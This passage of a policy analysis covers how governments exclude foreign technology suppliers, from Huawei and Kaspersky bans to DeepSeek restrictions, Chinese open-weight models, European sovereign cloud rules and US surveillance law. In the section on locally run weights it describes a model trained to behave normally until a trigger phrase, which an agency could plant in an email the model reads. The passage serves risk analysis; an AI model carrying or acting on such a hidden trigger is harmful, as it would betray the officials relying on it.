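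The European Union has less power to impose a ban, because its member states are responsible for national security. Its 5G toolbox of January 2020 recommended that governments assess each supplier's risk, including its ties to a foreign state, and keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network. By June 2023, 24 of the 27 members had adopted or were preparing laws to do this, but only ten had used them to restrict or exclude a supplier. Sweden ordered Huawei equipment removed from its 5G networks by January 2025. In 2025, Spain was reported to be storing court-ordered wiretaps on Huawei equipment. The European Commission proposed binding rules in January 2026.

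Germany had more to remove than most countries, because Huawei supplied over half of its 5G radio equipment by one consultancy's estimate. In July 2024 the government signed contracts with the three largest operators instead of issuing a ban. The operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest by the end of 2029, but they may keep the antennas. This arrangement is cheaper than full removal and takes central control away from the Chinese supplier, but it leaves Huawei's code running inside the radios.

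### Britain's two decisions in 2020

Britain tried to limit Huawei's role in its mobile networks without banning the company. The core of a mobile network holds the computers that identify subscribers and route their traffic, while the edge consists mainly of the masts and base stations that phones connect to. On 28 January 2020 the government barred high-risk vendors from the core and from sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases, and capped their share of the edge at 35 per cent. It chose a cap because only Ericsson and Nokia could replace Huawei on a large scale, and officials thought depending on two suppliers was also a risk.

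Mike Burgess, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, had already rejected the division between core and edge. In October 2018 he argued that 5G would move sensitive functions out towards the masts, so that a threat anywhere in the network would threaten all of it. British officials replied that operators could choose where to put those functions and keep them apart from Huawei's equipment. The policy changed before either view could be tested in practice.

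It changed because the United States issued a tighter chip rule on 15 May 2020. Huawei designed many of its own chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the most advanced of them with American tools. The new rule required a US licence for chips made to Huawei's designs with such tools, wherever the factory was. Once Huawei had used up its stockpile, it would have to sell the redesigned products that the NCSC could not vouch for.

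Ministers gave this as the reason for the ban they announced on 14 July. They were also under political pressure, as 38 Conservative MPs had voted in March to force Huawei out by the end of 2022, and Washington had warned that it might share less intelligence. The terms of the ban still fit the official explanation fairly well. Operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after December 2020 but could keep what they had until the end of 2027, and the ban did not cover 2G, 3G or 4G equipment. The government would probably not have allowed seven years if it had expected imminent sabotage.

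The government estimated that its decisions that year would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. A 2021 act gave it the power to enforce those decisions, and in October 2022 it sent legal directions to 35 companies. By then it had moved the deadline for clearing the network core from January to December 2023, and BT still finished slightly late.

| Measure | How it picks suppliers | What it covers | Timetable |
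|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2018 | General test of exposure to foreign orders | 5G networks | At once, for new networks |
| US section 889 | Five named companies | Federal purchases and contractors | August 2019 and August 2020 |
| US rip and replace | Huawei and ZTE | Smaller carriers' networks | A year from first payment, often extended |
| EU toolbox, 2020 | Each member's own assessment | Sensitive parts of 5G | None binding |
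| Germany, 2024 | Huawei and ZTE | 5G core, then management software | End of 2026 and end of 2029 |
| UK, July 2020 | Huawei | All 5G equipment | End of 2027 |

Britain did not help write the rule that ended its policy. A country's choice of supplier can depend on a third country's export law, even when the third country is its closest ally.

### Kaspersky, and China's own removals

Software is easier to remove than masts, and governments have set much shorter deadlines for it. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave civilian agencies 30 days to find any Kaspersky antivirus software on their systems and 90 days to start removing it. As in the case against Huawei, the department pointed to the law in the supplier's home country, which allowed Russian intelligence agencies to compel the company's help and to intercept data that crossed Russian networks. Congress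 wrote the ban into law that December. Kaspersky sued, and in November 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against it, accepting that Congress could act to prevent a risk without punishing the company.

In June 2024 the Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates at the end of September, and antivirus software soon loses its value without updates. That September many American customers found that Kaspersky's program had deleted itself and installed another company's product, UltraAV. Kaspersky had arranged the handover so that customers would keep some protection, but it also showed that a supplier can use an update to replace software on a customer's computer.

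China has applied Washington's logic to American suppliers, restricting them because of what their government might do. It excluded Windows 8 from government purchases in 2014. In 2019 it ordered state offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years, according to the Financial Times, with 30 per cent to be replaced in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. A 2022 directive, known as Document 79, told state-owned companies to replace foreign office and business software by 2027. These deadlines allowed time for domestic products to improve.

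### Bans on DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's free chatbot reached the top of the American app charts. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China. Within about two weeks, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, Taiwan barred government agencies from using the chatbot, several South Korean ministries blocked it, and Australia ordered DeepSeek's products off all federal government systems. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February.

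The bans came quickly because the product was new and free, and officials could delete it in minutes. Most of the bans also addressed the simple question of whether civil servants should disclose official information to a service run by a company in China.

American federal law soon covered the developer as well as the app, through two bans in the defence authorisation act for 2026. According to ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI law, section 1532 gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, along with AI from certain other listed or foreign-influenced companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* adds that this ban extends to systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The second ban, summarised in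 AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, keeps DeepSeek off intelligence agencies' systems.

The law firm Freshfields sees these clauses as following from section 889. That section covers equipment anywhere in a contractor's business, whereas the AI ban covers only what a contractor uses while performing the contract. The defence secretary can also grant waivers for purposes that include scientific research.

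Civilian agencies had no such general ban until DHS issued an order in October 2026. The order covers DeepSeek technology on the systems of every federal civilian agency, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Australia took a comparable step 20 months earlier.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

DeepSeek also publishes its weights, as do Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and by 2026 many American businesses were building products on them. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that July reopened an argument inside the US government about whether to stop this. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of reporting by Axios, lists measures that officials had considered over the previous year:

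- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, alongside Huawei;
- publishing official warnings about the laboratories' security;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for incidents;
- restricting Chinese open models under the Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains.

The administration adopted none of them because some officials feared they would stifle innovation. Several of those officials had left by July 2026, and advocates of restriction were gaining influence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a mix of purchasing rules, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings as more likely, which would discourage companies without banning anything.

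Adding a company to the Entity List might achieve less than either side expects, because the list mainly restricts what others may send to the company, not what they may take from it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on the list, and anyone can still download its models' weights. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) reports that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

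Hosting is easier to control than downloading. Few organisations own enough chips to run the largest open models, so most users will probably reach them through cloud companies, which governments can regulate. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting may be one of these, and it already relies heavily on American technology. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure that secures America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models to spread.

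Opponents of restrictions worry about who would gain. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, warned in July that the leading closed laboratories, already a duopoly by revenue, were trying to use the government to remove their open competitors. Chinese state media have made a related argument about cost. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026) contends that American start-ups are paying for the DeepSeek ban, and experts quoted in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) predict that restrictions would expose weaknesses in the American industry. Both outlets have an obvious interest in the matter, but even the House report, which is as hostile to Chinese models as any official document, supports much of the economic argument. It finds that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the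 market demands.

That report, published on 20 November after a seven-month investigation, examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. It argues that models will be harder to remove than Huawei's radios. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from, which makes it harder to find than a radio mast. The analogy is weaker on how long replacement takes, because the report refers to months of work to replace a model, whereas British operators got seven years to replace their Huawei equipment.

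The committees also combine complaints about dependence, theft and criminal misuse, which call for different remedies. On dependence, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. On theft, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in a joint advisory that September, accuse six firms of training their models on billions of tokens, or fragments of text, taken from American models. On criminal misuse, the report describes break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public accounts, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. Excluding Chinese models from government offices helps reduce those offices' dependence, but it does not undo the alleged theft or stop criminals from using the models.

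Congress is considering several bills. The broadest, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), are the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, and section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027. The FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. Section 1651 would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Huawei, or "derivative models" substantially derived from theirs. Neither had become law by mid-October. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and requiring a list of the AI components in a product. The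 recommendations do not include a general commercial ban.

Under other proposals, the US would compete with Chinese models instead of banning them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Zhou adds that in October the American start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, fewer than a fifth as many as Kimi K3.

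### A service abroad and weights at home

Section 1651 would exclude models based on who developed them, so a DeepSeek model would be forbidden wherever it runs. A narrower kind of rule depends on who operates the model. The Czech cyber security agency took this approach in July 2025, when it warned against DeepSeek's products but exempted open models that run locally without contact with the company's servers. Microsoft makes a similar distinction. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, yet Microsoft's cloud was offering customers a DeepSeek model. The Little Tech Association's proposed test is also of this kind, since it is lenient towards weights on domestic machines.

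Exempting models that run on a ministry's own servers makes sense if the concern is disclosure, because such a model sends nothing out unless the ministry lets it browse the web or call outside services. Even then, a firewall can limit where it connects. Network engineers can check what the model sends by watching the traffic, without understanding how the model works.

Running a model's weights locally protects partly against tampering. The supplier cannot change the file after the ministry has downloaded it, so the attacker Gilding describes, who waits inside the supplier to send a malicious update, can no longer use the usual method. This makes local weights safer than a Huawei base station, which needs regular patches from its maker. But the model could still contain a flaw trained in before release, which further training by an American company might or might not remove.

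An attacker could also control when such a flaw takes effect. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it reads a particular phrase, and a foreign agency could later put that phrase in an email or a planning application that the ministry's model will read. The agency would need no account on the system or connection to it, so an auditor applying the Little Tech test, which looks for continuing remote access, would find none.

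A developer has reasons not to plant a hidden flaw in its model. It gives the same file to everyone, including foreign researchers and its own country's companies, and discovery would ruin the product's reputation. A flaw does little harm in a tool that drafts press releases for an editor, but it could do a great deal in one that writes code for a power grid or filters the security alerts a human sees. Requiring that the model be run domestically is therefore reasonable for low-stakes work like the press releases, but too weak a safeguard for the more sensitive uses.

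A ban based on who developed the model closes that gap, but it is much wider. Section 1651 has to cover derivative models because a vendor could otherwise retrain a Chinese model slightly and sell it under a new name. But a model's origin is hard to prove from its weights alone, and honest contractors may not know which models are in the software they buy. Zhou expects government contractors to cut back on Chinese models generally, to be safe. Section 889 had a similar effect on cameras.

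The United States can do without Chinese models because the leading alternatives are American. A dependent state that excludes Chinese weights gives up many of the strongest models it could store on its own computers, and would probably replace them with American ones that it reaches over a network. That would reduce the risk of a flaw planted in China but increase the risk that Washington cuts off access. Britain, by contrast, could turn to suppliers in Sweden and Finland when it gave up Huawei. Even a state that prefers Chinese weights may not be free to keep them. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that open models are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one. If Congress applied the full approach of section 889 to AI, a European company that wanted Pentagon contracts might have to drop Chinese models whatever its own government thought of them.

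## Build under national control: the sovereign cloud precedent

A government that replaces a Chinese supplier with an American one still depends on a foreign government's decisions. Advocates of national control want the machines that run essential systems, and their operators, to be subject only to domestic law. Singh and Sengupta report that in April 2026 the French government began moving 2.5 million civil servants from Windows to Linux, a free operating system. David Amiel, the public accounts minister, said the state could no longer depend on products "whose rules, pricing and risks we do not control".

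The argument for national control is that a contract with a foreign company does not bind that company's government. Microsoft can promise a ministry that it will keep data private and the service running, but Congress or the president could stop it from keeping that promise. Inspecting Microsoft's code does not remove this risk, and neither does buying from a friendlier country, because governments change. If no foreigner can switch a system off, officials do not have to predict which foreign government will turn hostile.

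A working alternative under national control may also help a government bargain with foreign suppliers over price and terms, even if most of its offices stay with those suppliers. But domestic products are often weaker or more expensive. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford HAI review of products sold as sovereign, reports that even the sovereign versions of American clouds cost more and are harder to operate.

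Europe has been arguing over these trade-offs in cloud computing, the renting of computing power, storage and software over a network, since well before it worried about AI models. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to reduce foreign governments' legal or operational control over it. Demand for sovereign clouds exists because European providers have largely lost their home market. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law, puts their share at 29 per cent in 2017 and 15 per cent in 2022, with no recovery since. Three foreign companies control over 70 per cent of the market.

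### What American law can demand

The CLOUD Act of March 2018 grew out of a dispute over a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors had a warrant for them, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that it did not cover emails stored in Ireland. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. Communications and computing providers under American jurisdiction must now, when ordered to, hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. A European cloud company that does enough business in the United States could also receive such an order.

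The act did not lower the standard of proof. To read a message or file, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a crime. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The act also lets it object on the ground that disclosure would break another country's law, but only if that country has signed an agreement with Washington under the act, as Britain and Australia have. The EU began negotiating an agreement in 2019, but until it has one, a provider serving a French ministry must rely on the courts' general willingness to weigh foreign law. A judge can also forbid the provider from telling the customer about the order.

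Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) should worry a foreign ministry more, because it serves espionage rather than criminal justice. It lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States for up to a year at a time. The purpose must be to collect foreign intelligence, which includes information bearing on American foreign policy, so other countries' officials are legitimate targets. A special court approves the general rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect, but no judge approves each target. There were about 292,000 targets in 2024. Companies must help with the surveillance, and that year Congress extended this duty to more of those with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

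| | CLOUD Act | FISA section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criminal investigations | Foreign intelligence |
| Whose data | Anyone's | Foreigners believed to be outside the US |
| Judge's role | Approves a warrant in each case to read content | Approves general rules once a year |
| Provider's remedy | Ask the court to cancel or narrow the order | Challenge the directive in the special court |
| Does the customer find out? | Sometimes | Almost never |

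Europeans gained some protection from section 702 in 2022, when a presidential order limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created a body to review their complaints. The EU's General Court accepted these safeguards in September 2025, rejecting a challenge by French MP Philippe Latombe. But the order protects personal data, not state secrets, and any president can revoke it.

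Both laws concern disclosure, and neither lets the US government order a company to stop serving a customer. That power comes from sanctions and export controls, so an arrangement that protects a ministry's files from American investigators may do nothing to prevent the service from being cut off.

### Microsoft's answer under oath

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). As PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* recounts, a senator asked Carniaux to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. Carniaux said that he could not, but that this had never happened. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive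 data and Cloud Act*, the company told the senators it would provide the data if compelled.

The testimony mattered because Microsoft had spent years reassuring European governments about data centres on their own soil, and now a senior employee had said publicly that storing data there did not guarantee that US authorities could not obtain it. Lawyers already knew this, since the CLOUD Act is explicit. Carniaux's assurance that no such handover had ever happened is useful evidence about criminal warrants, but less so about section 702 orders, which are secret. A French manager might not know of one or be free to mention it.

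France's National Assembly ran its own inquiry into digital dependence, with Latombe as chair, and held 45 hearings before finishing in July 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026).

### Five ways to limit foreign control of a cloud

The simplest remedy is to store data locally. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all let European customers choose to keep data in Europe. This satisfies many privacy rules and keeps the data out of reach of courts in other countries it might otherwise have passed through. But local storage does not protect against an order to the company itself. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the companies have in effect admitted this. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. They would have no reason to make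 these promises if local storage put them outside American jurisdiction.

Local storage can even make a service easier to lose. In March 2026 an attack hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain, and Singh and Sengupta note that customers required to keep their data in that region could not switch to another. Ukraine's parliament, by contrast, allowed government data to leave the country days before the Russian invasion of 2022, and officials moved important registers to foreign clouds, out of reach of Russian missiles.

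Customer-held encryption keys give stronger protection. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time, which makes stored files unreadable to the company. An American court could still order Microsoft to produce the files, but it would receive only encrypted data. But software usually has to decrypt data to work on it. A backup can stay encrypted for years, while a mail server has to read messages to search them or filter spam. Holding the keys also doesn't stop a company from cutting off service, because it can close an account without reading the data.

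In a more ambitious arrangement, a local company runs the cloud and licenses the foreign software. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software, and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Delos, owned by the German software company SAP, is a similar Microsoft-based cloud for Germany's public administration. Google or Microsoft supplies the software but has no routine access to customers' data, so ordering the American company to hand over that data should produce nothing. Singh and Sengupta add that S3NS owns its hardware and that its licence lets it keep operating if the American side ends the relationship.

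Running software is much easier than maintaining it. A large cloud platform changes constantly, and its American developer writes nearly all the changes. If the updates stopped, a company like S3NS could keep its customers online, but it would soon have no fixes for newly found security flaws. To write its own, it would need the source code, the build tools and engineers who understood a product built by thousands of people at another company. Someone could also use the updates to tamper with the platform. A local operator can test each one before installing it, but British inspectors struggled to vouch for a much smaller set of Huawei products, even with full access to the code.

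Amazon's German subsidiaries own its European Sovereign Cloud, and only staff resident in the EU operate it, on infrastructure separate from the rest of Amazon's. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this offers narrower legal protection than the French ventures, because the parent company is still American.

Governments with secrets to protect can go further and install a disconnected cloud, run by their own cleared staff, that foreigners cannot read or switch off remotely. Examples include systems in Malaysia and Amazon's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. The German armed forces' IT company ordered one from Google in 2025. Updates arrive on physical media or through a controlled connection, so the government has time to examine them, but known flaws stay open for longer. Much about these systems is secret, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some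 of them are.

The last remedy is a domestic stack, in which a local company owns the data centre and runs either its own software or open-source software, which anyone may use and change. France's OVHcloud and Germany's STACKIT come closest to this among large European providers. The European Central Bank has chosen OVHcloud to host its digital euro project. No American company can withdraw the platform or be forced to give access to it. But the processors and much of the expertise behind the open-source software are foreign.

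Local ownership also protects data less once the provider expands abroad. In 2025 an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud to give Canadian police data stored on servers in Europe and elsewhere, because the company also did business in Canada. Its French parent objected that French law forbade it to comply directly. A European cloud company that expanded into the United States could face similar orders there.

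| Arrangement | Disclosure | Denial | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored locally | Company must still obey foreign orders | No protection | No protection |
| Customer-held keys | Protects stored data, not data in use | No protection | Little protection |
| Local operator, foreign software | Foreign orders do not bind the operator directly | No instant shutdown, but updates can stop | Operator can screen updates |
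| Isolated installation | Strong protection | Keeps running, but licence and updates can lapse | Possible before delivery or through updates |
| Domestic stack | Strong, if the owner has no foreign business | Depends on new chips and parts | Depends on the state's own security |

### The fight over ownership rules

Buyers cannot easily tell these arrangements apart by reading brochures, so France set formal criteria. Its cyber security agency, ANSSI, runs a certification scheme called SecNumCloud, and in March 2022 added rules against foreign control. A provider must have its headquarters in the EU and store and process its customers' data there. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 per cent each, and 39 per cent together. A foreign technology supplier must not have access to the customers' data, and the provider must be able to run the service without that supplier.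 A law of May 2024 requires French state bodies to use clouds with this kind of protection for particularly sensitive data.

The ownership limits rule out Amazon's subsidiaries but allow S3NS, which qualified in December 2025. Bleu was still working towards qualification in mid-2026, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. French critics objected that a platform made of Google's software could not be sovereign. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, replied that the certificate covers foreign legal demands and sudden shutdowns, and that no European cloud is free of foreign technology. He describes the rules fairly, but under them a SecNumCloud certificate gives little assurance about what happens a year after software updates stop.

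France then tried to have similar rules adopted across Europe. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, had been drafting a common certificate for cloud services, the EUCS, since 2019. Drafts from 2022 onwards reserved the highest level for providers not subject to foreign law. Italy and Spain supported this. The Netherlands, Ireland and several northern states opposed it, partly because they feared losing access to the best services and provoking a trade dispute. In early 2024 a new draft dropped the ownership criteria, and a group of European companies including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom protested. The certificate still did not exist in June 2026, when the European Commission promised to resume work on it. The Commission has now concluded that rules about ownership do not belong in a technical security certificate.

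Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2020 as a voluntary effort to set common standards that would let customers combine European cloud services and move between them, though many people understood it as a plan for a European rival to Amazon. The association then admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei as members. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in November 2021, complaining that the big foreign companies were steering the work. Gaia-X has since produced specifications, labels and projects for sharing data within industries, but it has not produced a large cloud or stopped European providers from losing market share, which standards alone were unlikely to do.

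The Commission tried a scoring system next. In October 2025 it published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a tender of its own, worth up to €180 million. Bidders had to reach a minimum level on each of eight objectives, on a scale from zero to four. The Commission then combined the results into a weighted score:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, including ownership | 15% |
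| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

An average is a poor measure of this kind of risk because, once a bidder has passed the minimum, strong results on supply chain or sustainability can offset exposure to foreign law. A good environmental record does not protect a ministry's files from an American court order. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, made much the same complaint. Protection from foreign law therefore depends on how high the buyer sets the minimum levels.

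### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of 3 June 2026 would replace the average with four levels, and a provider would have to meet every requirement of a level to claim it. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026), by the law firm Covington on Inside Global Tech, lists the requirements for each level.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; a foreign-controlled provider must not be obliged to report unexploited flaws to its government |
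| 2 | All staff in the EU; measures against foreign access, interruption and sanctions; audits of foreign source code |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with an exception for approved countries |
| 4 | EU ownership without exceptions; no foreign control over the development or maintenance of any software component |

Each level deals with a different danger. The level 1 rule on unexploited flaws fits China's 48-hour reporting rule. Level 2 brings back the method Britain applied to Huawei, although auditing a whole cloud platform would be a far larger task than anything the British centre attempted. Level 3 would suit a company like S3NS, but level 4 would apparently exclude it because Google develops and maintains the software. The proposal thus requires a solution to the problem of updates only for the most critical work, such as defence.

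American-owned companies would probably not qualify for level 3. An approved country must have no means of forcing a cloud company to interrupt its service or apply sanctions that Europe does not recognise, but American sanctions law gives the United States that power. The country must also offer European providers an open market and equal access to public contracts.

Companies may assess themselves for level 1 but need an independent audit for the other levels. Each member state would have a year after the law enters into force to decide which public activities contribute to "the preservation of public order" and whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would use level 1. An office that had to change provider would get at most 12 months, but Singh and Sengupta estimate that a large regulated organisation needs 12 to 36 months to leave a provider without losing performance.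 Public bodies could also claim an exemption, and many probably would, if no suitable service existed or compliance were disproportionately expensive.

The trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the proposal discriminatory in Peters (2026), *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. The law firm CMS makes the more careful argument, in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, that ownership and jurisdiction are blunt tests of risk when technology comes from all over the world. They are poor guides to whether software is safe, but they are the right tests of whether a company can be forced to disclose data, because the CLOUD Act depends on which company controls the data and which courts have jurisdiction over it.

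Others think the proposal is too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), a report for the European think tank Open Future, concludes that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up open European alternatives, because it treats dependence as an information security problem. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* notes that the rules mostly require local storage for ordinary work, which leaves that market to the American companies. A separate clause requires authorities to give some credit for European technology when they buy cloud services and AI systems, but the suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, according to Inside Global Tech.

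The law is still some time from taking effect. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 18 November. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that some members of the European Parliament wanted to reduce dependence on foreign clouds. If the law entered into force in mid-2027, the last compulsory migrations might not finish before mid-2029.

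### Leaving American office software

Europe's longest experience of replacing foreign technology is with office software. The EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT products and services, according to a Commission strategy that Inside Global Tech quotes, so the potential market for replacements is large. Several public bodies have moved part of their work to open-source software, whose licence no supplier can revoke.

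| Public body | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French gendarmerie | Office programs from 2005, Linux from 2008 | About 100,000 computers on Linux by 2024 |
| City of Munich | Decided in 2003 to adopt Linux | About 15,000 computers moved by 2013; council voted in 2017 to return to Windows |
| Austrian armed forces | Microsoft Office to LibreOffice | About 16,000 workstations by September 2025 |
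| Schleswig-Holstein | Office programs and email, with Linux to follow | More than 40,000 mailboxes moved by October 2025 |

Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, has published the most about costs. For 2026, it expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees and spend a one-off €9 million on the migration. These are the government's own figures, and they exclude the time staff lose learning new programs. Judges and other officials complained publicly about problems with the email migration in some places, and the responsible minister apologised.

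Munich is the usual cautionary example. Its staff complained about incompatible documents and clumsy programs, while defenders of the project blamed poor organisation of the city's IT and a new mayor who preferred Microsoft. Both accounts are partly true. A city that stops using Word has trouble exchanging documents with neighbouring organisations that still use it, and less trouble if they switch too. The gendarmerie avoided much of this trouble because it is a national force with one chain of command, and because it changed its office programs three years before its operating system. The International Criminal Court also decided in 2025 to stop using Microsoft's office software, after the United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor.

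Replacing an office suite removes a dependence on one supplier's goodwill, but it is easier than replacing a frontier model. Free word processors do nearly everything most officials need, and office software changes slowly, while frontier models change quickly and have no comparable free substitute.

### Why a model has to read the prompt

Some of the remedies used for cloud services work less well for AI models, and encryption loses the most effectiveness. A language model computes on the content of each prompt, so the machine that runs it must have the text in readable form. A ministry can hold the keys to its encrypted archive, but to have a hosted model summarise a file, it must decrypt the file and send it. An AI agent that searches thousands of documents to answer one question exposes far more than a person who pastes in a paragraph.

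Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, but their methods are still much too slow for large models. A more practical technique, confidential computing, encrypts the chip's memory during computation so that the data centre's administrators cannot read it. The chip also issues a signed statement of which software is running, which customers can check to see whether the provider has changed it. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since the H100. Confidential computing reduces the number of people who could read a prompt, but the customer must still trust the chip's maker and whoever wrote the approved software, and both are usually American.

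Prompts may also stay on the provider's servers after the model has answered. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept text that business customers sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Microsoft had a similar limit for the OpenAI models in its cloud, and both companies let approved customers opt out of storage. Anthropic usually deleted prompts sooner, but if they broke its rules it could keep them for up to two years. These periods change often and differ between a company's consumer app and its business services, so prompts sent from an official's personal account may be kept for a different length of time than those sent from the ministry's.

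A court can override a provider's deletion commitments. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The order lasted until late September and did not cover enterprise customers or customers whose agreements required OpenAI to store nothing. Such an agreement therefore protects a ministry better than a short deletion period, because the provider has no stored records to hand over. But it protects only past conversations, since under section 702 the US government can also require a provider to help it collect communications as they happen.

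A local operator such as S3NS can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission. The developer of a closed model would first have to trust the operator with the weights, its most valuable secret. Google has offered its closed Gemini models for use on machines isolated from the internet since 2025.

Models are better suited to national control than clouds in one respect, because a file of weights doesn't need security updates. A cloud platform that stops receiving them becomes dangerous within months, as attackers learn of flaws that nobody is repairing. The software used to run a model does need updates, but a government can often use open-source programs, which have many contributors and no single supplier.

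### What vendors sell as sovereign AI

Companies have noticed the demand. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that compares AI with the struggle over national control of oil, warns that private suppliers may end up defining sovereignty on their own terms. To examine those terms, Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the main offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and some smaller companies as of June 2026. They found that most of these offers rearrange a country's dependence rather than end it.

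Nvidia promises the most. Its "AI factories" are complete data centres for AI, which a national telephone company usually operates, and Nvidia also supplies open-weight models and tools for adapting them. This gives a country real control over who runs the system and where the data stays. But it also makes the country more dependent on Nvidia, because switching to chips from AMD or Intel would require rewriting much of its code. The offer is also subject to American export controls, which delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion a year, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

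OpenAI sells access to its models and does not claim to offer independence. The review counted 18 partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme, about half of them involving data centres and six concerned only with education. Partners can customise the models but cannot inspect or alter the underlying system. The programme also operates in coordination with the US government, so it is poorly suited to a country worried about Washington. A partner can also lose promised capacity without any government order, as Britain did when OpenAI chose to shelve its data centre project there in 2026.

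Smaller companies outside the United States also depend on foreign suppliers. India's Sarvam trains models on mainly Indian data, and Sovereign Australia AI plans to build an Australian model, but every company in the sample relied on foreign chips, cloud partners or models. James Landay, who co-wrote the review, told Stanford HAI that countries that finance their start-ups can become more independent.

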